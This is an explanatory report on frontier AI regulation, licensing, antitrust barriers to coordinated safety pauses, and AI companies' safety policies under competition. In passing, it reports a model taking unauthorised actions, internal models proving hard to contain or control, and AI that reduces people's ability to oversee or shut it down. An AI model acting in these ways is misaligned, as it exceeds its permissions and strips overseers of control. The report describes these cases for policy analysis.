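New York and Illinois regulate large frontier developers without licensing them, so a developer doesn't need the state's permission to release a model. From January 1, 2027, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the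 Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A revenue threshold puts large firms at a slight disadvantage, whereas people usually worry that rules like these will drive out small firms and leave the market to large ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue pays 2% of it, while a developer just below the threshold pays nothing. The law then makes large firms slightly easier to undercut instead of sheltering them from competition, and the firms best placed to undercut them are not audited.

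A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay small. A developer that makes 15 cents of profit per dollar of revenue would need about $567 million in revenue after crossing the threshold before it was better off than just below it.

A 2% disadvantage won't drive a large developer out of business. The revenue threshold is a more serious problem. It reflects a firm's ability to pay, but a new company could train a dangerous model long before it had $500 million in sales. For firms above the threshold, New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, a tenth of the compliance cost assumed here, and bad publicity may deter them more.

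### The case for licensing and the charge of capture

On the day the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic asked for firmer rules, written into law and applied equally to every frontier developer. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) similarly argued that the June order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

The case for licences is strongest on timing. Fines can arrive years late, as Meta's did, and no fine reverses a catastrophe. A licensing authority can refuse permission before anyone gets hurt. If it finds that a firm's reviewers are overloaded, it can also stop the firm's revenue that day. The threat of immediately losing revenue seems to have kept nuclear plant owners careful.

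Opponents reply that somebody will control the authority. Kristian Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right* (2026) that even a voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established firms. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about politicians and predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a tool for whichever administration inherits it. The events of that June support the institute's fear more than Stout's. Anthropic was one of the established firms, and both it and OpenAI had praised the order when Trump signed it.

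The evidence for capture by industry comes mostly from what companies have proposed. On the day of the order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for federal law. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Large developers would hire independent auditors every year. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI wants to do this without "locking today's industry structure into law".

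In a commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) doubts that it would work out that way. Audits and evaluations would be a "tollbooth" for a startup reaching the frontier, and OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold is or who pays. The developer would choose and pay its own auditor. CAISI would design its tests with the companies it measures, partly from figures they supply, and would also have to recruit staff from them. Khan considers the tests the most durable source of influence, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

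The tollbooth objection is probably the weaker of the two for frontier developers. For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, $10 million is a small expense. It would matter far more to a regional lender or a small firm selling AI-drafted reports, so a licence for firms that use AI would need much lower fixed costs than one for firms that build it.

Khan's point about the tests is harder to answer. Companies could influence them in ways few outsiders would notice, and the resulting rules would cost a newcomer money while letting an established developer release a model that CAISI had warned against. In fairness to OpenAI, an evaluator with no power to block a release can't be used to keep new firms out.

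Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests, much as the FAA can ground an aircraft. This power would protect better against a catastrophe, but it would also make influence over the tests more valuable. Nobody can infer a company's motives from such a proposal, because a developer that fears its own technology might ask for the same law as one that fears competition.

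Khan suggests that the government do the assessments itself. There are only about five frontier developers, and a draft bill in Congress implies a budget for CAISI of roughly $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer. Public assessment would spare newcomers the cost of an auditor and end the auditor's dependence on its client. The government would still need experts who had worked at the companies, so Khan also wants cooling-off periods and rules on conflicts of interest.

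### Models that anyone can download

Licensed developers would also have to compete with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can run because their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the administration's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little legal room to regulate them.

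Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

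The gap is wider for hacking and other cyber skills. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

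| Source | What it compares | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Two leading open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures compare public releases. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, so their real lead could be longer.

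Still, free models take only three to seven months to catch up, which limits how much a developer can gain from any protection from competition, whether it comes from a licence, dominance or a regulated price. If a new model earns $50 million a month in rent until a free one matches it, it earns about $150 million over three months or $350 million over seven. To keep earning rent, the developer has to keep releasing better models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had followed it with 5.1 and 5.2 by December.

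Developers' need to stay ahead puts pressure on oversight. If every release waited 30 days for a government review, and the developer couldn't use that time for its own testing, a 93-day lead would shrink to 63 days. The 18 days that Fable 5 spent under export controls equalled about a fifth of such a lead. A licensing authority that wants careful reviews has to complete them within a few months, or accept that some customers will switch to models it never examined.

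Those models may come with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't enforce safeguards. Khan adds that the developer can't observe safety incidents either, so a duty to report them means little for open models.

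The lag matters much less where the authority licenses the use of AI rather than the model. A lender that runs Kimi on its own computers still needs permission to lend. It has an address, its borrowers can complain, and it depends on the courts to collect its debts, so an authority can make human review a condition of the licence, whichever model the lender uses. A firm selling AI-drafted market reports from abroad has none of these ties, and a licensing rule is unlikely to bind it.

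## May competitors agree to keep oversight?

If no authority requires firms selling AI services to keep human review, competitors could agree among themselves to keep it. They wouldn't need a regulator to set their prices or decide who may enter the market. But antitrust law might forbid such an agreement, and each firm would be tempted to break it.

### Why willing firms may need a promise

Suppose two lenders serve the same region, and both would like to keep their reviewers. If both do, each earns $10 million a year. If only one secretly drops review, it wins many of the other's customers and earns $18 million that year, while the other earns $2 million. If both drop it, prices fall, errors increase, and each earns $4 million.

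Each lender earns more that year by dropping review, whatever the other does. It earns $18 million instead of $10 million if the other keeps review, and $4 million instead of $2 million if the other drops it. Both therefore drop review, although both would earn more if both kept it.

A promise can hold if the lenders compete year after year, because a lender that cheats loses the other's cooperation. Call the yearly profit under the agreement c, the profit in the year of cheating d, and the yearly profit after the agreement collapses p. Let δ be the value a firm puts today on a dollar of next year's profit. Keeping the promise for good is worth c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d this year plus δp/(1 − δ) from all later years. The firm keeps its promise if

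δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

With profits of 10, 18 and 4, the right-hand side is 8/14, so each lender must value next year's profit at 57% or more of this year's. At an interest rate of 10%, a dollar next year is worth 91 cents today, which is well above 57%, so the agreement holds.

Suppose AI lets a lender without reviewers process as many applications as it can attract, and the profit in the year of cheating rises to $40 million. The figure becomes 30/36, or 83%. The agreement still holds when next year's dollar is worth 91 cents, but the margin is much smaller. A 10% chance each year that a newcomer eliminates both lenders' profits would cut that value to 82 cents, below the 83 cents needed, and each lender would cheat.

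Slow detection has the same effect. If cheating takes two years to come to light, the cheat collects $40 million twice, and the agreement holds only if a dollar two years away is worth at least 83.3 cents today. It is worth 82.6 cents.

Agreements are also harder to keep among many firms. If four lenders shared the same total profits, each would earn $5 million under the agreement and $2 million after it collapsed. A lender that could still earn $18 million by cheating would keep the agreement only if it valued next year's profit at 81% or more of this year's, up from 57%.

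The threat that an agreement will collapse doesn't deter a firm that expects cheating to give it a lasting lead. If the firm would earn $12 million a year after the collapse, and less than that by complying, it gains by cheating however much it values future profits. Developers of the most capable AI may be in this position.

A contract could help. If a court would make a firm that cheated pay $22 million in damages, the firm's profit that year would drop from $40 million to $18 million, and the figure would fall back to 57%. But courts don't enforce agreements that antitrust law forbids, so antitrust law affects both whether firms may make a promise and whether it will last.

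### Two legal tests

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that American courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal per se, without considering any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

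If the two lenders agreed to charge at least $260 a loan so that both could pay their reviewers, they would be fixing prices, whatever their reasons. Felstead gives a similar example in which AI developers promise not to undercut one another so that each can fund safety research. An agreement on prices would protect the money for oversight most directly, but it is also the most clearly illegal kind.

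An agreement among lenders to have a person review every refused application is easier to defend, because each lender can still set its own prices and make as many loans as it likes. A court would probably judge such an agreement case by case. A challenger could still argue that review restricts output by limiting how many applications a lender can handle.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state governments and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. If the review agreement were illegal and had raised the price of a million loans by $10 each, the lenders could owe borrowers $30 million.

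### The engineers' safety defence

In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding. They couldn't discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen them. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to hasty, inferior work and endanger the public.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition is dangerous in a particular industry, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition produces better results, and that judges may not make an exception on that ground. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

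The society's argument closely resembles the case for shelter, and the Court rejected it. For that reason, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. But he says a judge might be more sympathetic if the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies.

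The engineers' rule also had a weakness that an oversight agreement could avoid. It covered simple and complicated projects alike, and it didn't require anyone to check a design. An engineer could earn a higher fee without doing any extra work, just as a monopolist could afford reviewers but not hire them.

### Four ways to pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed plan for cooperation between AI developers, called "coordinated pausing", in 2023. Under their plan, evaluators test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

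Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What commits the developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High, because a court could condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor, who tells each developer when to pause | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still halts another's work |
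| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the developers are obeying the law |

Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the arrangement instead of condemning it outright. The Supreme Court took that approach to college sports in 1984, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on rules. The comparison is a little strained, since AI developers can sell models without agreeing on anything.

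A pause needs firm commitments, prompt notice of failures, ways to check compliance and penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also help prove in court that the developers had an illegal agreement. A vague understanding is legally safer but much less likely to work. In the formula for a stable promise, inspections shorten the time before a developer that cheats is discovered, and penalties reduce what it gains, so removing either for legal reasons makes the pause more likely to collapse.

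Companies can already cooperate on a good deal of safety work without agreeing to a pause. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) notes that American law provides for case-by-case assessment of joint research ventures and limits damages to the actual loss. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would protect joint work on a better test but not a promise to stop when a model fails it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

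### From proposal to lawsuit

In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the developer Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

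On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an industry-wide slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them.

Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that they argued a joint slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They didn't object to any company slowing down by itself. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on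 pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver.

The subscribers have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement. Courts have held that rivals who merely watch and follow one another haven't conspired. But publicly agreeing to a rival's proposal looks more like a commitment than silently matching its price. A sympathetic government can't remove the legal risk by itself, since private customers like these subscribers can sue even if the Justice Department doesn't object.

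### What the antitrust agencies have done

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on how competitors could work together, which had been in place since 2000. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) quotes the agencies' explanation that the guidelines no longer offered "reliable guidance". On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines.

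Several groups used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, proposed that the agencies presume that AI research ventures are lawful if they are reasonably limited to work such as research, testing and validation. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would weigh the effects of an agreement to pause instead of condemning it outright.

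By August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, and their officials sounded wary. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about improper information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he didn't oppose guidance on cooperation in general. By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

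### The exemption bills

Only Congress can protect companies from private lawsuits as well as from the agencies. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a matching bill, H.R. 9914. The Senate bill would exempt companies that share information about certain AI risks or help one another reduce them. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if the companies first notify the Justice Department in writing.

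The bill lists six risks, including AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, damages critical infrastructure or improves itself in a dangerous way. The most relevant here is AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down. Developers could therefore agree to hold back a model that evades monitoring.

The lenders' reviewers, by contrast, mostly catch wrong decisions about individual applicants, and an unfair loan refusal isn't on the list. The lenders could argue that running the model without reviewers weakens their ability to oversee it, but the bill seems aimed at more dramatic failures.

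A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action had any other purpose. This would be hard to prove for an agreement that also protects profits. If two developers delayed their new models for three months and each earned an extra $150 million from its existing model, a plaintiff would ask whether they had delayed for the money. The Justice Department could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall, even if the companies had good motives.

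Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the case for the bill. Suppose several developers want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but each fears losing ground if it waits alone. They could solve the problem by agreeing to wait together, but such an agreement might count as an illegal limit on output. The article also quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to stop foreign companies copying their models. (The authors' organisation advised the bill's sponsors and supports it.)

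Congress has exempted security work from antitrust law before. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, but companies remained cautious until Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. That law covered information and assistance, while the new bill would also let competitors agree to hold back products.

The bills had modest support from both parties when they appeared. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) listed one Republican co-sponsor in the Senate, and five Republicans and four Democrats in the House. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a separate, narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In October, the companies were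 still asking Congress and the agencies for a broad exemption.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that AI developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

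### Carmakers that agreed to do less

The experts' suspicion has some basis. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over equipment to reduce smog. The companies had presented their joint work since the 1950s as an effort against pollution, but the department alleged that they had agreed not to compete over the equipment. They shared patents without charge, so none could gain much by inventing a better device, and they promised to install new equipment only on a date that suited them all.

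According to the department, the carmakers agreed in 1964 to tell California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. California then approved four devices made by outside companies, and the carmakers fitted their own to 1966 models after all.

The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tested the allegations. The decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and made them license the shared patents free to anyone who asked.

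The European Commission punished a similar agreement in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. A car with a bigger AdBlue tank can use more of the fluid between refills. At regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

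The companies admitted their part in the cartel. BMW and Volkswagen paid fines totalling €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others. The Commission had never before condemned a cartel only for limiting technical development, without price fixing.

Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people other than the car's buyer, much as a lender's reviewers protect applicants who never become customers. Competitors therefore find it easier to keep an agreement to do less than an agreement to do more. A carmaker that broke an agreement to do less would have paid for a bigger tank that few buyers valued, whereas a lender that breaks a promise to keep reviewers saves money. If the law lets competitors discuss oversight freely, they may find it easiest to agree that most of it is impractical.

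### Terms that separate a safety agreement from a cartel

A safety agreement should require the safeguard itself rather than guarantee the profit that is supposed to pay for it. The engineers agreed about fees and left the quality of the work to each member. Two lenders could instead agree that a trained person with authority to reverse the decision will spend at least 20 minutes on every refused application, while each lender sets its own prices.

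The agreement should also set a minimum level of oversight that any member may exceed, and let members advertise when they do. The German carmakers treated the legal minimum as a maximum. California learned that exhaust controls were feasible because companies outside the American carmakers' agreement had built them, so members of an oversight agreement should be free to show that better oversight is possible.

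A pause can't meet this condition in the same way, because it limits what developers may do. It needs a specific danger as its trigger and an expiry date, with the option to renew. Otherwise, developers could keep earning money from their old models long after they had dealt with the danger.

Firms have to know whether the others are complying, but they don't need to see one another's costs or launch plans. An independent auditor can inspect each firm and tell the others only whether it passed. This matters because Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the American agencies continue to focus on competitors that share sensitive information. The European Commission objected to some of what the carmakers had discussed, but it accepted their work on a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks, which made refilling easier without limiting how clean a car could be.

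Newcomers should be able to join an oversight agreement on the same terms, and established firms shouldn't control the standard. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit, a cheaper rival. The steel makers won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them. Established AI developers could similarly write an oversight standard that requires methods only they can afford.

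Someone outside the industry also needs to see the agreement and have the power to end it. The exemption bill only partly meets this need. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department of a joint delay but wouldn't need its approval. The law would keep the notice from the public, and the bill sets no time limit. Its explicit ban on price fixing and market sharing applies only to the part about sharing information and assistance, although a company would struggle to prove that it had fixed prices exclusively for safety.

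Even a well-written agreement doesn't bind firms that refuse to sign it. If every closed developer paused for six months and the Chinese company that makes the best open-weight model kept its pace, that company would erase their three-month lead about halfway through the pause. It might slow down too, since Chinese developers partly train their models on the output of American ones. But a longer pause would need Chinese developers' agreement, and Congress can't exempt American companies from other countries' competition laws.

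## What have AI companies done under competition so far?

No licence, regulated price or antitrust exemption has protected the companies that build the most capable AI models from competition. Two of these companies have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Those policies, and what the companies did after adopting them, are the most direct evidence on whether competition makes AI developers cut safeguards.

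### Few firms, short leads

In December 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. We can't infer from this concentration alone how much slack the leaders have, meaning the time and money a firm can spend on caution without losing its position. Slack also depends on how soon customers could get an equally good model elsewhere.

A company can have a large market share and still have little slack. In September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market, and its GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, according to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Users' ratings implied that the top model would beat the second-ranked one only 55.3% of the time and the fourth-ranked one 57.7% of the time. OpenAI still led clearly in users and revenue, but observers thought the leading developers'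 prices barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to the pure price competition described earlier, in which even a large share brings almost no rent.

AI companies' leads over their rivals are still short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would cut a closed developer's 93-day lead over the best open-weight model by about 45%.

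Developers can also pay for safety staff with investors' money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, when prices were near cost, because investors expected large profits later. Such funding lasts only as long as investors are willing to wait for those profits.

There are therefore few leading developers, and they have little protection from competition. Their record shows how companies behave when they are closely matched, but it is much weaker evidence of what a company would do with a lead of several years.

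### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model has "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, the framework also requires safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides.

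In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets four conditions: the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

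The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model without safeguards raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 3%, and a second raises it only to 3.2% because attackers already have most of what they need. OpenAI could conclude that relaxing its safeguards would add just 0.2 percentage points. Every other developer could make the same calculation, so one careless release might lead developers across the industry to loosen their safeguards.

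Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, described the new version as better structured than the old one but not "much of a commitment", since it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The update came shortly after reports, mentioned by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it changed its testing because it could now improve models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert-led reviews.

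OpenAI's best-documented decision under the framework was to strengthen its safeguards, and the clause that permits weaker ones isn't evidence that the company has weakened any. In August 2026 it tested an upcoming model called Astra and couldn't rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security, monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, and a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI took these steps while its closest rivals were at most a few months away.

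### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March it added new capability thresholds but dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, because it now considered that approach needlessly complex. In May it narrowed the security standard for its next level to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft. It began applying the standard the same month. Anthropic did not mention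 rivals in explaining either revision, though the timing of the May change might suggest that it was in a hurry.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten on February 24, Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other developers do. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

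In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons besides competition. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it had expected to need were also beyond any single company. Its example was security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND considers such security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Protection from competition might have given Anthropic more time to work on that problem, but wouldn't have solved it.

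Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with promises that depend on where its rivals are, and this change is more relevant to the argument about shelter than the criticism is.

| Anthropic's position when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model | What it promises |
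|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| Neither | No fixed promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety |

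In the promise in the first row, Anthropic says it expects to be more careful when nobody is close behind, which is much like the case for shelter from competition. But the promise lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped considering its lead significant at one month, the promise would result in at most two months of delay.

That promise may soon matter. Anthropic ties "highly capable" to a threshold for automated research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released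 model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. With rivals only a few months behind, Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else will soon have such a model, so the company is probably in the third row.

Smaller revisions in 2026 tightened some requirements and loosened others. In April the company gave the trust that helps govern it the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped requiring that all regular-clearance staff receive the complete reports and set a minimum of 200 employees instead, citing the sensitivity of the information. That month it also required itself to disclose when it removes material from the public version.

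### Delayed training and withheld models

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. It paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

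In late November, Amodei disclosed a separate delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training Anthropic's next model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

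OpenAI may be holding models back too. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these stronger models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their company could release its strongest models safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

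Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training is stronger evidence against the race models than a decision to withhold a finished model. A company that withholds a model loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, and rivals can't train on its output, so withholding it may not hurt the company's chances of being first. A company that starts training late gives up part of its lead, which the race models predict it won't do voluntarily. However, outsiders can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started, and Amodei disclosed the delay after the heads of rival companies had publicly backed a slowdown, so he may have expected Anthropic to lose less of its lead.

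Competition for staff might encourage AI companies to be more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Skilled researchers can value a safeguard even when customers don't. By the same reasoning, a merger that left researchers with fewer employers to choose from would weaken the effect.

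But Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up everyone else. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's standards are too low to justify the race it encourages. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

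### A challenger that gave up test scores

Moonshot, a Chinese challenger that gives its AI models away, provides an example that suggests companies can adopt safeguards without having resources to spare. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

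The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement and released a model far more capable at hacking than the last one. It did give up the remaining sixth for the safeguard, which is one of the few kinds that can last after people download a model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro remained the best open-weight model on a general index, so losing hacking skill evidently didn't ruin it commercially. A safeguard that barely affects what most customers want costs a company little, however much competition it faces. Human review is a harder test of whether safeguards can survive competition, because it adds expense and delay to everything a customer asks for.

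### Safeguards that don't need people

Several of the developers' measures do without human checking. OpenAI's monitors scan Astra's written reasoning and flag anything risky. Anthropic plans to collect records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic aimed for the system to match everything that outside participants in its reward programme could find, and met that target in October 2026, nearly three months early.

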